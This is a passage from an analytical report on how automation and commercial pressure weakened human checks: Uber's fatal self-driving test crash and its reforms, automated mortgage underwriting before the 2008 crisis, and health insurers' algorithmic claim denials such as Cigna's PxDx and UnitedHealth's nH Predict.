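The claim that the unit was under pressure in general has better support. Mother Jones' *Uber Really Shouldn't Be In the Driverless Car Business* (2018) quotes a *New York Times* report on company documents that called Khosrowshahi's visit "Milestone 1: Confidence". The report also said Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per human intervention in Arizona. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber planned to launch a self-driving service in the state by December.

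A target of this kind can discourage operators from taking control when they should. After the crash, Uber acknowledged in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Employees also blamed bonuses that rewarded reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had ended them.

At a staff meeting, Khosrowshahi and the head of the unit, Eric Meyhofer, rejected the investigation's portrayal of the unit. But according to the transcript in Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, Khosrowshahi admitted that Uber had made mistakes and said it was "radically changing" how it developed and tested its cars.

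### The warning of 13 March

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit's testing operations, sent an 890-word email to seven executives and lawyers, including Meyhofer and the head of software. He warned that the software was dangerous and that the operators lacked proper training, according to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*, which first reported the email. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that Miller proposed putting a second person back in each car.

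Miller also wrote that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February", as Corbett (2018) reported in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*. That would be about 14 cases in one month, whereas Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents in 18 months. The figures may be compatible, because the records covered only self-driving mode and Miller may also have counted damage from ordinary driving.

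The email shows that someone at Uber had identified two of the weaknesses that later contributed to Herzberg's death. It is weaker evidence that executives ignored a warning, because five days was little time to change a testing programme. They could have suspended testing while they investigated, as Uber did the day after the crash. But there was no separate safety department, so a manager in Miller's position had to persuade the people responsible for the programme's progress.

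### Who bore the consequences

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their inattention. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

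Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article.

Vasquez was at fault, since she knew the rule against phones and an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death. But Uber had chosen a design that relied on one person's attention to prevent a crash, and punishing that person does little to discourage a company from choosing such a design again.

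Arizona had required almost nothing of Uber. A 2015 order from the governor let companies test self-driving cars without applying for permission. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the state's oversight committee met only twice and that officials collected no safety information from the companies. A new order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement from companies that tested cars with nobody inside. Uber did not have to submit one because its cars carried an operator. The state thus treated the operator as a sufficient safeguard without asking how the company supervised operators or kept them alert.

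Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 other companies could still test in the state exactly as Uber had. California already required a permit. Pennsylvania published guidance in July 2018, strongly influenced by the crash, that asked companies testing above 25 mph to use a second operator or give a lone operator extra training. Pennsylvania's permits were voluntary, though all six companies testing there had obtained one.

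### What Uber changed

Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. It had restored or strengthened each of the missing layers:

- Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on while Uber's software was driving.
- Uber ended action suppression, let braking build up four times as fast, and allowed the car to brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision.
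- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.
- Each car had two operators again. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.
- A new safety department, separate from the development and testing teams, took over training and operational safety. Any employee could ask for a halt to testing.

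Uber then replayed the Tempe crash in a simulation with its September 2018 software. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path, started braking more than four seconds before the impact, and avoided her.

The simulation suggests that Uber had fixed the specific faults, but it is limited evidence of general safety because Uber ran it itself and already knew the scenario the software had to handle. Uber also reported that ending action suppression had not increased false alarms, but this was at 25 mph. False braking could be a bigger problem at 45 mph, the speed Uber had used in its Tempe tests.

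### The call for mandatory safety assessments

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had encouraged developers to publish assessments of their own safety measures, but it did not require the assessments or judge whether the measures were adequate. By November 2019 only 16 developers had submitted one, although 62 had permits to test in California. That December, the NTSB (2019) recommended that NHTSA make the assessments mandatory for anyone testing on public roads and evaluate whether the safeguards they described were appropriate, including how companies monitored operators. The NTSB also asked Arizona to require a risk plan from developers and have experts review it before granting a permit.

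NHTSA (2020) declined in March 2020, arguing that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to improve transparency and safety. The first argument has some force against a pass-or-fail test of how well a car recognises pedestrians. In his Senate testimony, *Highly Automated Vehicles*, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) acknowledged that such a "vision test" would be difficult to develop. But even without one, a regulator can ask whether a company has a safety plan and whether anyone checks that its operators are watching the road, and Uber would have had trouble answering either question well in March 2018.

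Requiring the assessments without evaluating them might achieve little. Knight Capital, for example, overlooked the router when it assessed its own trading controls. An outside reviewer would be more likely to ask what was missing.

NHTSA said it would reconsider the recommendations when there was more agreement about how to evaluate these systems. Both recommendations were therefore unmet in March 2020, but that reply does not show whether they are still unmet in 2026.

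## Automated mortgage approval before the 2008 crisis

In the 1990s, American mortgage lenders began using software to do much of the work of approving home loans. Over the following decade, lenders and the firms that bought their loans competed for business by accepting weaker applications, and borrowers defaulted in unprecedented numbers after house prices began to fall in 2006. This case involves many companies, unlike the Boeing and Uber cases, which each involve one. The companies applied similar scores and rules to millions of loans, including loans that borrowers repaid. Economists could therefore test whether commercial incentives had weakened the checks, but they reached different conclusions.

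### From paper files to credit scores

For most of the twentieth century, an employee called an underwriter read each application on paper and decided whether the loan was safe enough to make. Underwriters weighed the borrower's credit history, ability to repay and the value of the house, without a fixed procedure. This allowed prejudice, which official rules sometimes required. According to a history of underwriting from Duke University, the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, told appraisers in its 1936 manual to give lower values to minority neighbourhoods. Congress made this illegal in 1968.

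Much of the pressure for uniform standards came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies chartered by Congress. They buy mortgages from lenders and turn many of them into securities, which pay investors from borrowers' monthly payments. They also promise to pay those investors if borrowers default. Before the 1990s they applied simple cut-offs, such as a maximum loan for a house of a given value, and refused any loan that failed one.

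In 1989 Fair Isaac and Company introduced the FICO score, which ranks people by how likely they are to miss a payment or default within the next two years. Most scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk. The score is based on a person's borrowing record and doesn't include income or savings.

Fannie and Freddie then built statistical models that combined the score with other facts about the loan. In their tests, the models predicted default better than human underwriters, provided that staff had entered accurate information. During the 1990s, the two companies turned these models into software, Fannie's Desktop Underwriter and Freddie's Loan Prospector, and distributed it to lenders. An employee typed in the main facts, and the program recommended approval or rejection. Many lenders soon built similar systems.

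The software was faster and more consistent than people, but lenders began to collect only the documents it required, and some stopped checking income. If an applicant earns $4,000 a month but claims $8,000, and would owe $2,000 a month in debt payments, the software calculates that debt will take 25% of the applicant's income when it will really take 50%. The credit score cannot show that the income is false, because it is based on how the applicant handled earlier debts, which may have been much smaller.

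Loans with little documentation had a legitimate use for self-employed people with good credit and irregular earnings. They also became part of the very large market for subprime and Alt-A loans. Subprime loans go to borrowers with poor credit histories, while Alt-A loans usually go to people with good scores but some other risk, such as undocumented income. The two types together made up nearly 40% of mortgage lending in 2006, according to *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

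### Market share at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

By 2005 Fannie was losing business because lenders were approving loans that it would not buy. *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, describes a strategy meeting that June. Thomas Lund, who ran Fannie's lending on family homes, told senior colleagues that the company could "stay the course" or "meet the market where the market is". Staying the course would protect the quality of its loans but reduce its revenue and market share and weaken its relations with important customers.

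Fannie Mae's board chose to keep its existing strategy for the time being, while preparing to compete in riskier loans. Internal reports show that by September the company was already buying more of them. The following January its chief financial officer, Robert Levin, proposed to "increase our penetration into subprime", and the board agreed within a month. Like the minutes of Boeing's 2013 meeting about MCAS, these documents record the commercial reasoning at the time.

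Fannie also overrode its own model for pricing loan guarantees, regularly charging lenders lower fees than the model estimated would cover the risk. When Mark Winer, who was responsible for the model, warned that fees on Alt-A loans were too low, Levin asked him, "Can you show me why you think you're right and everyone else is wrong?" A senior vice president told the commission that the low fees were meant to win market share.

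Fannie's chief executive, Daniel Mudd, replied that the model was unreliable because many of these loans had little history. He was probably right, but uncertainty about a new kind of loan is normally a reason to charge more for guaranteeing it. JPMorgan's traders later showed the same selective doubt, questioning a risk model only after it had put them over their limit.

Staff whose job was to challenge risky decisions had little support. When Fannie appointed Enrico Dallavecchia as chief risk officer, its chairman assured managers that Dallavecchia had not come to be a "business dampener". In July 2007 Dallavecchia complained to Mudd that the company planned to take more credit risk while cutting his department's budget. He had earlier described Fannie's control processes as among the weakest he had seen in his career. He later told the commission that he was tired and upset when he wrote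 to Mudd and had overstated his view.

Freddie Mac's chief executive dismissed its long-serving chief risk officer, David Andrukonis, partly because they disagreed over relaxing lending standards. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac noted their riskier purchases in every examination report, but never told them to stop and kept describing their credit risk management as prudent or strong.

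### Exceptions

Lenders also approved loans that failed their own rules. This can be sensible when the borrower has what lenders call a compensating factor, such as large savings that offset a slightly low score. *Testimony of Vicki Beal* (Beal, 2010) gives the example of a borrower who scores 640 when the rule requires 650. It contrasts such cases with severe ones, such as a missing application form or a claimed income implausible for the borrower's job.

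The documents used to sell mortgage securities to investors usually disclosed that there were exceptions to the lender's rules. A typical document said that "a substantial number" of the loans might be exceptions, without stating how many there were or how serious they were. An investor reading it could not tell what share of the loans met the rules.

Several former employees told the commission that managers overruled the people who checked loans. Richard Bowen, who supervised underwriters at Citigroup, testified that a chief risk officer there changed large numbers of decisions from "turn down" to "approved". Darcy Parmer, a fraud analyst at Wells Fargo, said the bank funded at least half of the loans she flagged for fraud. These accounts deserve some caution because they are recollections given after the crisis by people who had been in dispute with their employers.

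The evidence about New Century, once the second-largest subprime lender, is better because it comes partly from internal documents. Its quality assurance staff reported severe errors in the loans they audited. Brad Morrice, then chief operating officer, recommended removing those results from the statistics used to track loan performance, and the company later closed the quality assurance department. Internal auditors rated the loan production department unsatisfactory in seven of nine reviews in one year. The head of the lending business cut the auditors' budget, complaining that they were trying to dictate business practices.

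### Failing loans that banks bought anyway

Wall Street banks bought loans in large pools, turned them into securities and sold those to investors. Before buying, a bank usually hired an outside firm to check some of the files. The largest of these firms, Clayton Holdings, compared each loan it checked with the lender's rules and the bank's requirements. It graded the loan as meeting the rules, failing them but having adequate compensating factors, or failing outright. The bank could then refuse a failing loan, ask for a lower price, or waive the failure and buy it.

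From January 2006 to June 2007 Clayton reviewed 911,039 loans. HuffPost reported that 255,802 of them, or 28%, failed outright, and that clients waived 100,653 of those failures. The rates varied considerably between clients:

| Client | Loans that failed | Failing loans waived | Waived loans as a share of all reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 20% | 33% | 6% |
| Goldman Sachs | 23% | 29% | 7% |
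| JPMorgan | 27% | 51% | 14% |
| Citigroup | 42% | 31% | 13% |
| Deutsche Bank | 35% | 50% | 17% |
| Freddie Mac | 35% | 60% | 21% |
| All clients | 28% | 39% | 11% |

These figures do not show which clients were most cautious, because a bank with strict requirements will see more failures and may reasonably waive more of them. Beal described Deutsche Bank as one of the tougher clients. Clayton's grades also measured compliance with rules, so a borrower could still repay a loan that Clayton had graded as failing.

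The sampling probably did more damage than the waivers. Beal put the usual sample at 10% to 20% of a pool, and towards the end of the boom it fell as low as 5%. In a pool of 10,000 loans with a 10% sample, reviewers would examine 1,000 and fail 280. At the average waiver rate, the bank would buy about 110 of those and reject 170. If the other 9,000 loans were of the same quality, another 2,520 failing loans would go unreviewed. The check would remove about 6% of the pool's failing loans, or 10% if the bank waived none.

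This calculation assumes a random sample. Some banks deliberately sampled the loans that worried them most, so the rest of the pool would have had a lower failure rate. But a failure rate of 28% was a strong reason to examine more files, and banks seldom seem to have done so.

Some lenders put rejected loans into the next pool. A former compliance manager at the lender Fremont said the company would keep offering a loan until buyers had rejected it three times. If buyers sampled a random 10% of each pool, only about one in 100 loans rejected once would be sampled in both of the next two pools.

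Clayton had some independence that Boeing's authorized representatives lacked, because it earned a flat fee for each loan, whatever grade it gave. But its reports belonged to the banks, which did not show them to investors. The issuers of the securities paid the rating agencies, which did not examine individual loans. Clayton could identify a bad loan, but it could not stop the sale or warn the eventual buyer.

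Clayton's former president, Keith Johnson, concluded that banks often accepted loans that had failed review to keep their relationship with a lender, which could otherwise sell its loans to a competitor. His account is plausible, and he had an unusually wide view of the market, but it is one outsider's inference and weaker evidence of motive than Fannie Mae's strategy papers.

### The dispute over the score of 620

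A lender that sells a mortgage passes on most of the risk of losing money if the borrower defaults, so selling might make lenders careless. This is difficult to test by comparing sold loans with kept ones, because they may differ in other ways.

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010), Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues looked for borrowers who were almost identical except in how easily a lender could sell their loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had cautioned against lending to people with credit scores below 620, and the economists argued that private investors adopted this cutoff as a rule of thumb. A borrower with a score of 621 is hardly safer than one with 619, but on this theory the first borrower's loan would be much easier to sell.

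Keys and colleagues studied more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little documentation, lenders had sold more than twice as many with credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 defaulted more often, although they should have been very slightly safer. The difference was roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point, compared with an average default rate of about 5% within two years. The economists concluded that lenders had checked these borrowers less carefully because they expected to sell the loans.

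The economists tried to rule out other explanations. Loans with full documentation had a similar jump in numbers at a score of 600, but no significant difference in defaults. That fits the theory, since a lender has less to find out when the borrower's income is already on file. They also examined Georgia and New Jersey, where laws against predatory lending temporarily made loans harder to sell. The differences at 620 shrank while the laws were strictly enforced and returned soon after their repeal.

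Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, offered a different explanation for the jump. In the 1990s Fannie and Freddie had told lenders to use score cut-offs to decide how thoroughly to examine an applicant, and underwriting software spread the practice. A close examination takes time and finds more problems among people with low scores, so a lender may reasonably reserve it for those below 620. More applicants just above the line than just below it then get loans, and more of them default, even if the lender keeps every loan.

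The data used by Keys and colleagues contained only loans that lenders had sold, a serious gap because it hid what share of loans was sold at each credit score. If a lender made 100 loans at a score of 619 and sold 80, then made 200 at 620 and sold 160, the number sold would double, but the chance of selling any one loan would be 80% at both scores. If loans on both sides of the 620 cutoff were equally likely to be sold, selling could not explain why lenders screened one side less carefully.

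Bubb and Kaufman used records that included loans lenders had kept. They found jumps in the number of loans and in defaults at credit scores of 620 and 660, but no jump in the share of loans that lenders sold. The pattern also appeared among loans too large for Fannie and Freddie to buy, and it continued in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for mortgage securities had closed.

Bubb and Kaufman also objected to the test that used state laws. Those laws restricted risky lending directly, and for some loans they required lenders to believe that the borrower could repay. The laws could therefore have changed how lenders checked borrowers, regardless of any effect on loan sales. Bubb and Kaufman found that the laws had no effect on the share of loans sold.

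Keys and colleagues answered that this analysis hid the jump in private sales by mixing two separate markets, one supplying Fannie and Freddie and the other supplying private investors. Bubb and Kaufman replied that 18% of the loans in their main sample for 2003 to 2007 had belonged to both Fannie or Freddie and private securitisers at different times, so the markets can hardly have been separate. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) then used data on both sold and bank-held loans and still found that securitisation affected lenders' checks on subprime borrowers with little documentation, through both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them.

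Bubb and Kaufman make the stronger argument about the credit score cutoff of 620. Defaults would jump there whether or not selling loans made lenders careless, so the jump doesn't show whether it did. Selling loans may still have made lenders equally careless on both sides of the cutoff. But Bubb and Kaufman's results suggest that large buyers could control how lenders examined applicants, which makes Fannie and Freddie's decision to accept riskier loans more important.

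### Models that failed when incentives changed

A model can also become unreliable while its formula and inputs stay the same. Rajan, Seru and Vig, in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied subprime loans issued between 1997 and 2006. They fitted a model of default to loans from a period when lenders sold relatively few of their loans, then applied it to loans from a period when lenders sold many. The model predicted too few defaults, especially among borrowers with low credit scores or little documentation.

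Their explanation concerns what lenders know but do not record, such as whether an applicant's job is secure. Consider 100 applicants with the same score, stated income and loan size. Twenty have insecure jobs and a 30% chance of default, and the other 80 have a 5% chance. A careful lender asks about the jobs and turns the 20 away, so 5% of its loans default and the model learns to predict a 5% default rate for applicants with these figures.

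If the lender later drops its human checks and approves all 100 applicants, ten of them will default on average. The model will still predict 5%, because nothing it measures has changed. Its accuracy depended on those checks, which were never part of the model, and lenders had less reason to pay for them once they sold most of their loans.

Comparing predictions with outcomes would eventually expose the error, but rising house prices delayed this. *Understanding the Boom and Bust in Nonprime Mortgage Lending* (Belsky and Richardson, 2010) explains that borrowers who had trouble making their payments early in the boom could refinance or sell their homes at a profit. A lender could therefore see few defaults even among borrowers who could never afford their payments, and conclude that its software was working well.

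Unlike the comparison at 620, this study follows a change over time, and other things changed too, as new kinds of loan appeared and house prices eventually fell. But the errors were concentrated among borrowers for whom the data contained the least information, as the explanation predicts.

### Wallison's dissent

Peter Wallison, a commission member from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thought his colleagues had blamed the wrong pressure. In *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, Wallison (2011) argues that the crisis would not have happened without government housing policy. A 1992 law set goals for the share of mortgages bought by Fannie and Freddie that had to serve people on low and moderate incomes. He argues that too few of these people qualified under the old standards, so the companies and their competitors had to lower them.

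Wallison relied on research by Edward Pinto, a former chief credit officer at Fannie, who counted 27 million subprime and other risky loans by 2008, about half of all American mortgages. Low interest rates, foreign money and optimism about house prices had all been present before without such a crisis. In Wallison's view, the new factor was the number of weak loans, and the commission's majority never explained why standards had fallen.

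The commission's majority concluded that the housing goals had contributed only marginally to the risky purchases. All but two of the dozens of Fannie employees and regulators who discussed the subject with the commission said the goals were not the main reason for those purchases. Most Alt-A loans went to higher-income borrowers and did not count towards the goals. Freddie's analysis found that the loans it bought specifically to meet the goals caused a smaller share of its losses than it had expected, and that its major losses came from ordinary business.

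Wallison dismisses much of this as opinion gathered after the event. That objection is fair in general, but Fannie's executives had good reason to blame the government for their losses, so their admission that they were pursuing market share is more credible than most accounts given afterwards. Fannie's strategy papers from 2005 also support their account.

Pinto's count depends on a broad definition of a risky loan. Staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission rejected his claims, according to a report by Democratic congressional staff described in Inside Mortgage Finance's *AEI's Wallison, Pinto Faulted by FCIC Staff*. That report is partisan, but Belsky and Richardson cite Pinto's own estimate that Fannie and Freddie accounted for only 11% of the Alt-A loans turned into securities in 2005. Private firms created almost all the securities backed by subprime loans, although Fannie and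 Freddie bought some of them. The commission also found that, among borrowers with similarly low credit scores, loans belonging to Fannie and Freddie went seriously overdue much less often than loans in private securities.

Wallison is right that the goals had some effect. Mudd acknowledged that once the goals rose above half of Fannie's purchases, the company had to give preference to loans that counted toward them. Freddie's chief executive said that the risk officer he dismissed had worried about relaxing standards to meet the goals. The goals look like a real but secondary pressure. The other three Republicans on the commission did not accept Wallison's single-cause explanation either.

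### Lending rules since the crisis

Congress addressed undocumented income in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's ability-to-repay rule, which took effect in January 2014, requires a mortgage lender to reasonably conclude that the borrower can repay, and to check the income or assets it relies on against records such as tax returns or payslips. A borrower facing foreclosure can raise a breach of the rule even against an investor who bought the loan, so the lender's failure can now cost the investor money.

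Lenders get legal protection for "qualified mortgages", which cannot have features such as a balance that grows over time. For several years, a loan could qualify simply because Fannie or Freddie was willing to buy it. The main test is now how far the loan's interest rate exceeds the market average, on the reasoning that lenders charge more for riskier loans. That reasoning is weakest when lenders compete hard, as Fannie's low guarantee fees showed.

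In November 2025 Fannie, which the government has controlled since 2008, removed the minimum score of 620 for new loans assessed by Desktop Underwriter. The software now bases its assessment on the borrower's whole credit record and other facts about the loan. This does not necessarily weaken the safeguard. A borrower with a score of 610, a steady income and large savings may well be safer than one with 630 and neither, and lenders must now verify income. But the old minimum was visible to anyone, and Fannie can adjust a model's settings with much less public attention. Whether the change proves sound will depend on whether loans to people below 620 default about as often as the software predicts, including when house prices are not rising.

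Discrimination is a separate problem with credit software. A model that never uses race can still reject one racial group more often, because it penalises something more common in that group. This is known in American law as disparate impact, and a lender may have to justify it even if nobody intended it. Lenders test for it by comparing approval rates between groups, then looking for another model that predicts default equally well with a smaller gap.

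Federal agencies entered 2026 with little interest in requiring such tests. In April 2025 the president had ordered them to give disparate-impact cases low priority, arguing that the doctrine pushes businesses to consider race to avoid lawsuits. In July the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to declare that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover it. The bank regulators' April 2026 guidance on models still covers credit models, but it is not enforceable.

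Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, and lenders must still tell rejected applicants the main reasons they were rejected. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Lenders therefore still have a legal reason to test their models, but they also have a reason to avoid it. A test that finds a problem creates evidence for a rejected applicant's lawyer, and federal examiners are now less likely to ask why a lender never ran one.

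## Algorithms and doctors' review in health insurance claims

American health insurers have less freedom than mortgage lenders to replace human checks with software, because many states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The doctor should examine the patient's records and judge whether the treatment was medically necessary, meaning that the patient's condition called for it. If the doctor simply signs whatever the software recommends, the review is only nominal, because the doctor hasn't seen the information needed to catch a mistake.

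### How Cigna rejected claims in batches

Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, covers or administers plans for about 18 million people. In a 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It worked as follows:

1. Cigna listed the diagnoses for which it would pay for certain tests and procedures, which typically cost a few hundred dollars each.
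2. When a claim arrived, software compared its diagnosis with the list.
3. If the two did not match, the software marked the claim for denial.
4. A Cigna medical director signed a batch of these denials electronically, without opening the patients' files.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. At five minutes a claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. These figures do not give a denial rate because it is unclear how many claims Cigna's PxDx system approved.

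Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built Cigna's PxDx system, explained that a nurse and a doctor normally screened each claim before a medical denial. This could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying a small claim was often cheaper than questioning it. If a review costs $200 and the claim is for $300, reviewing saves money only when more than two thirds of such claims are unjustified. When a denial costs almost nothing, it saves money far more often. The expense of a doctor's time had therefore protected patients with small claims, even when no doctor looked at them. Muney was certain that PxDx had saved billions of dollars.

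The best evidence of a commercial motive is a 2014 company presentation, made when Cigna was considering adding a test for nerve damage to the list. At the time, Cigna paid for every such test without review. In the presentation, it estimated that adding the test would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and acknowledged that the change would "create a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. Some of the refused tests may have been useless, but the presentation leaves little doubt that savings were part of the decision.

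Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes. Faster payment is a good reason to automate approvals, but Cigna could have automated them and still had doctors read the claims that did not match. Faster payment also cannot explain the use of PxDx for the nerve test, which Cigna was already paying for without review. Cigna added that PxDx never denies care, because it applies only after the patient has been treated. This is true of the treatment already given, but a patient left with an unexpected bill may well avoid the next test.

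Muney's defence is stronger. He said the system targeted care that Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful, and that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors, which makes medicine more expensive. If a test is never useful for a given diagnosis, a doctor's review adds little. But that is an argument for changing the law, and meanwhile patients received letters signed by doctors who had not looked at their records. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with state law. A former executive said Cigna staff had thought the idea might fall into "a legal gray zone", but the legal department approved it.

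### nH Predict and the length of a stay

PxDx affected who paid for care that patients had already received, but prior authorisation can affect whether patients get care at all, because it requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval in advance. The practice is common in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. The government pays these insurers a set amount for each member, so they keep more of it when members use less care.

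The largest savings come from post-acute care, which helps people recover after they leave hospital. In 2022, traditional Medicare paid an average of about $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility and $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. For the report, the staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers.

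In 2021 UnitedHealthcare began moving management of its members' post-acute care to naviHealth, which its parent group had bought the year before. A naviHealth algorithm called nH Predict compares each patient with similar past patients and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. It projected 16.6 days for one patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019, before the purchase. According to the patient's attorney, naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day.

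An average like this is useful for planning but makes a poor cut-off. Suppose half of a group of similar patients need 10 days of care and the other half need 23. The average is 16.5 days, which is wrong for all of them. If the insurer stops paying on the 17th day, the slower half lose about a week of care they need. The cut-off doesn't change what the insurer pays for the faster half, who have already gone home, so nothing offsets that loss to make the cut-off fair on average.

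The insurer can avoid this if its staff treat the estimate as a starting point and examine each patient. But the health news outlet STAT, which the subcommittee cites, found that managers had set performance goals that included keeping strictly to the algorithm's recommendations. A reviewer who disagrees with the software then risks a worse appraisal, which weakens the review even though a person still makes every decision.

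UnitedHealth says that nH Predict guides care but does not decide coverage, and that only human reviewers can issue a final denial. A January 2022 presentation described a naviHealth coordinator using nH Predict to "determine optimal" placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm made admission decisions.

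### What the denial rates show

UnitedHealthcare refused a much larger share of post-acute requests in 2022 than in 2019, although its overall denial rate hardly changed:

| UnitedHealthcare requests for prior authorisation | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |

Only the overall rate was public. Post-acute requests are a small part of the total, so a regulator watching the published figure would have missed the change.

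nH Predict may not explain the rise, although 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed this care. The algorithm mainly predicts how long patients will stay, whereas these figures count requests for admission that the insurer initially refused. UnitedHealthcare was also introducing other software. In early 2021 it tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent others to staff. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the test produced "faster handle times" and more denials, and the extra denials resulted from evidence that the original reviewers had missed.

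That explanation could be right, because software that finds overlooked evidence might make reviewers stricter and more accurate. The company could have checked by asking independent clinicians to re-examine some of the extra denials. The subcommittee found no sign that members had come to need less post-acute care. But some studies have found that Medicare Advantage patients use less of this care than patients in traditional Medicare and do equally well or better. Most of those studies use data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealthcare's denials rose.

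The documents from CVS give clearer evidence of motive. In October 2022 CVS estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 hospital and other inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. It put the savings from 225,000 denials at $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. Earlier that year CVS had shelved a plan to require prior authorisation less often, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". Insurers can legitimately refuse unnecessary care, but CVS stood to gain so much more from a denial than from a quick approval that it had little financial reason to look for mistaken denials.

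### Why appeals correct so little

Patients can appeal against a denial, first to the insurer and then to an outside reviewer. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he was short of vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on the grounds that he had no previously documented deficiency, a requirement that would rule out coverage for anyone's first test. The outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test.

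Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx denial. At that rate, if it refused 1,000 claims of $300 each, 50 people would appeal, and Cigna would keep $285,000 even if all of them won. Losing those appeals would cost it very little, because the winners would receive only what Cigna already owed them.

In Medicare Advantage, too, patients appeal against only a small percentage of denials, and the insurers themselves reverse the vast majority of those. This reversal rate can overstate how often denials are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and insurers may reverse a denial after the doctor sends missing paperwork. Critics often treat it as an error rate, as in the claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time, which comes from a lawsuit that relied on denials reversed on appeal. The federal health department's Inspector General produced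 a better estimate by examining a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019. It found that 13% met Medicare's rules, which would be about 85,000 wrongful denials across the year.

That figure is far below 90%, but it is still a serious failure, since most of those patients probably never appealed. Delay also makes appeals less useful in post-acute care. A patient whose coverage ends this week must pay the nursing facility or leave, and a decision next month cannot make up for the missed treatment.

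Reversals could do more good if insurers used them to correct the rules that produced the denials. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group met to discuss the high number of post-acute appeals and reversals. It wanted to make "the correct decision early in the process" and considered using machine learning to flag cases likely to lead to an appeal. The subcommittee suspected that the company wanted to be careful only with patients who might appeal, but it is unclear from the emails whether this was the aim. An insurer should study its reversals and approve every similar request, because approving only those from people likely to appeal would reduce reversals but leave just as many wrongful denials among everyone else.

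### The lawsuits and the new rules

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, reports that the case has survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information (Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*). The allegations that the algorithm decided coverage and that it was usually wrong remain unproven.

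Two Cigna members sued over PxDx in California. The Hospitalist reports their claim that Cigna broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Their description of the system closely follows ProPublica's, including the 1.2-second average, so the complaint adds little independent evidence. Most of the well-documented facts about both companies come from their own records, which journalists and Senate staff obtained without a court ruling on either system.

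A California law passed in 2024 bars health insurers' software from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. Since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may make that decision. The software must also consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on data about groups of people.

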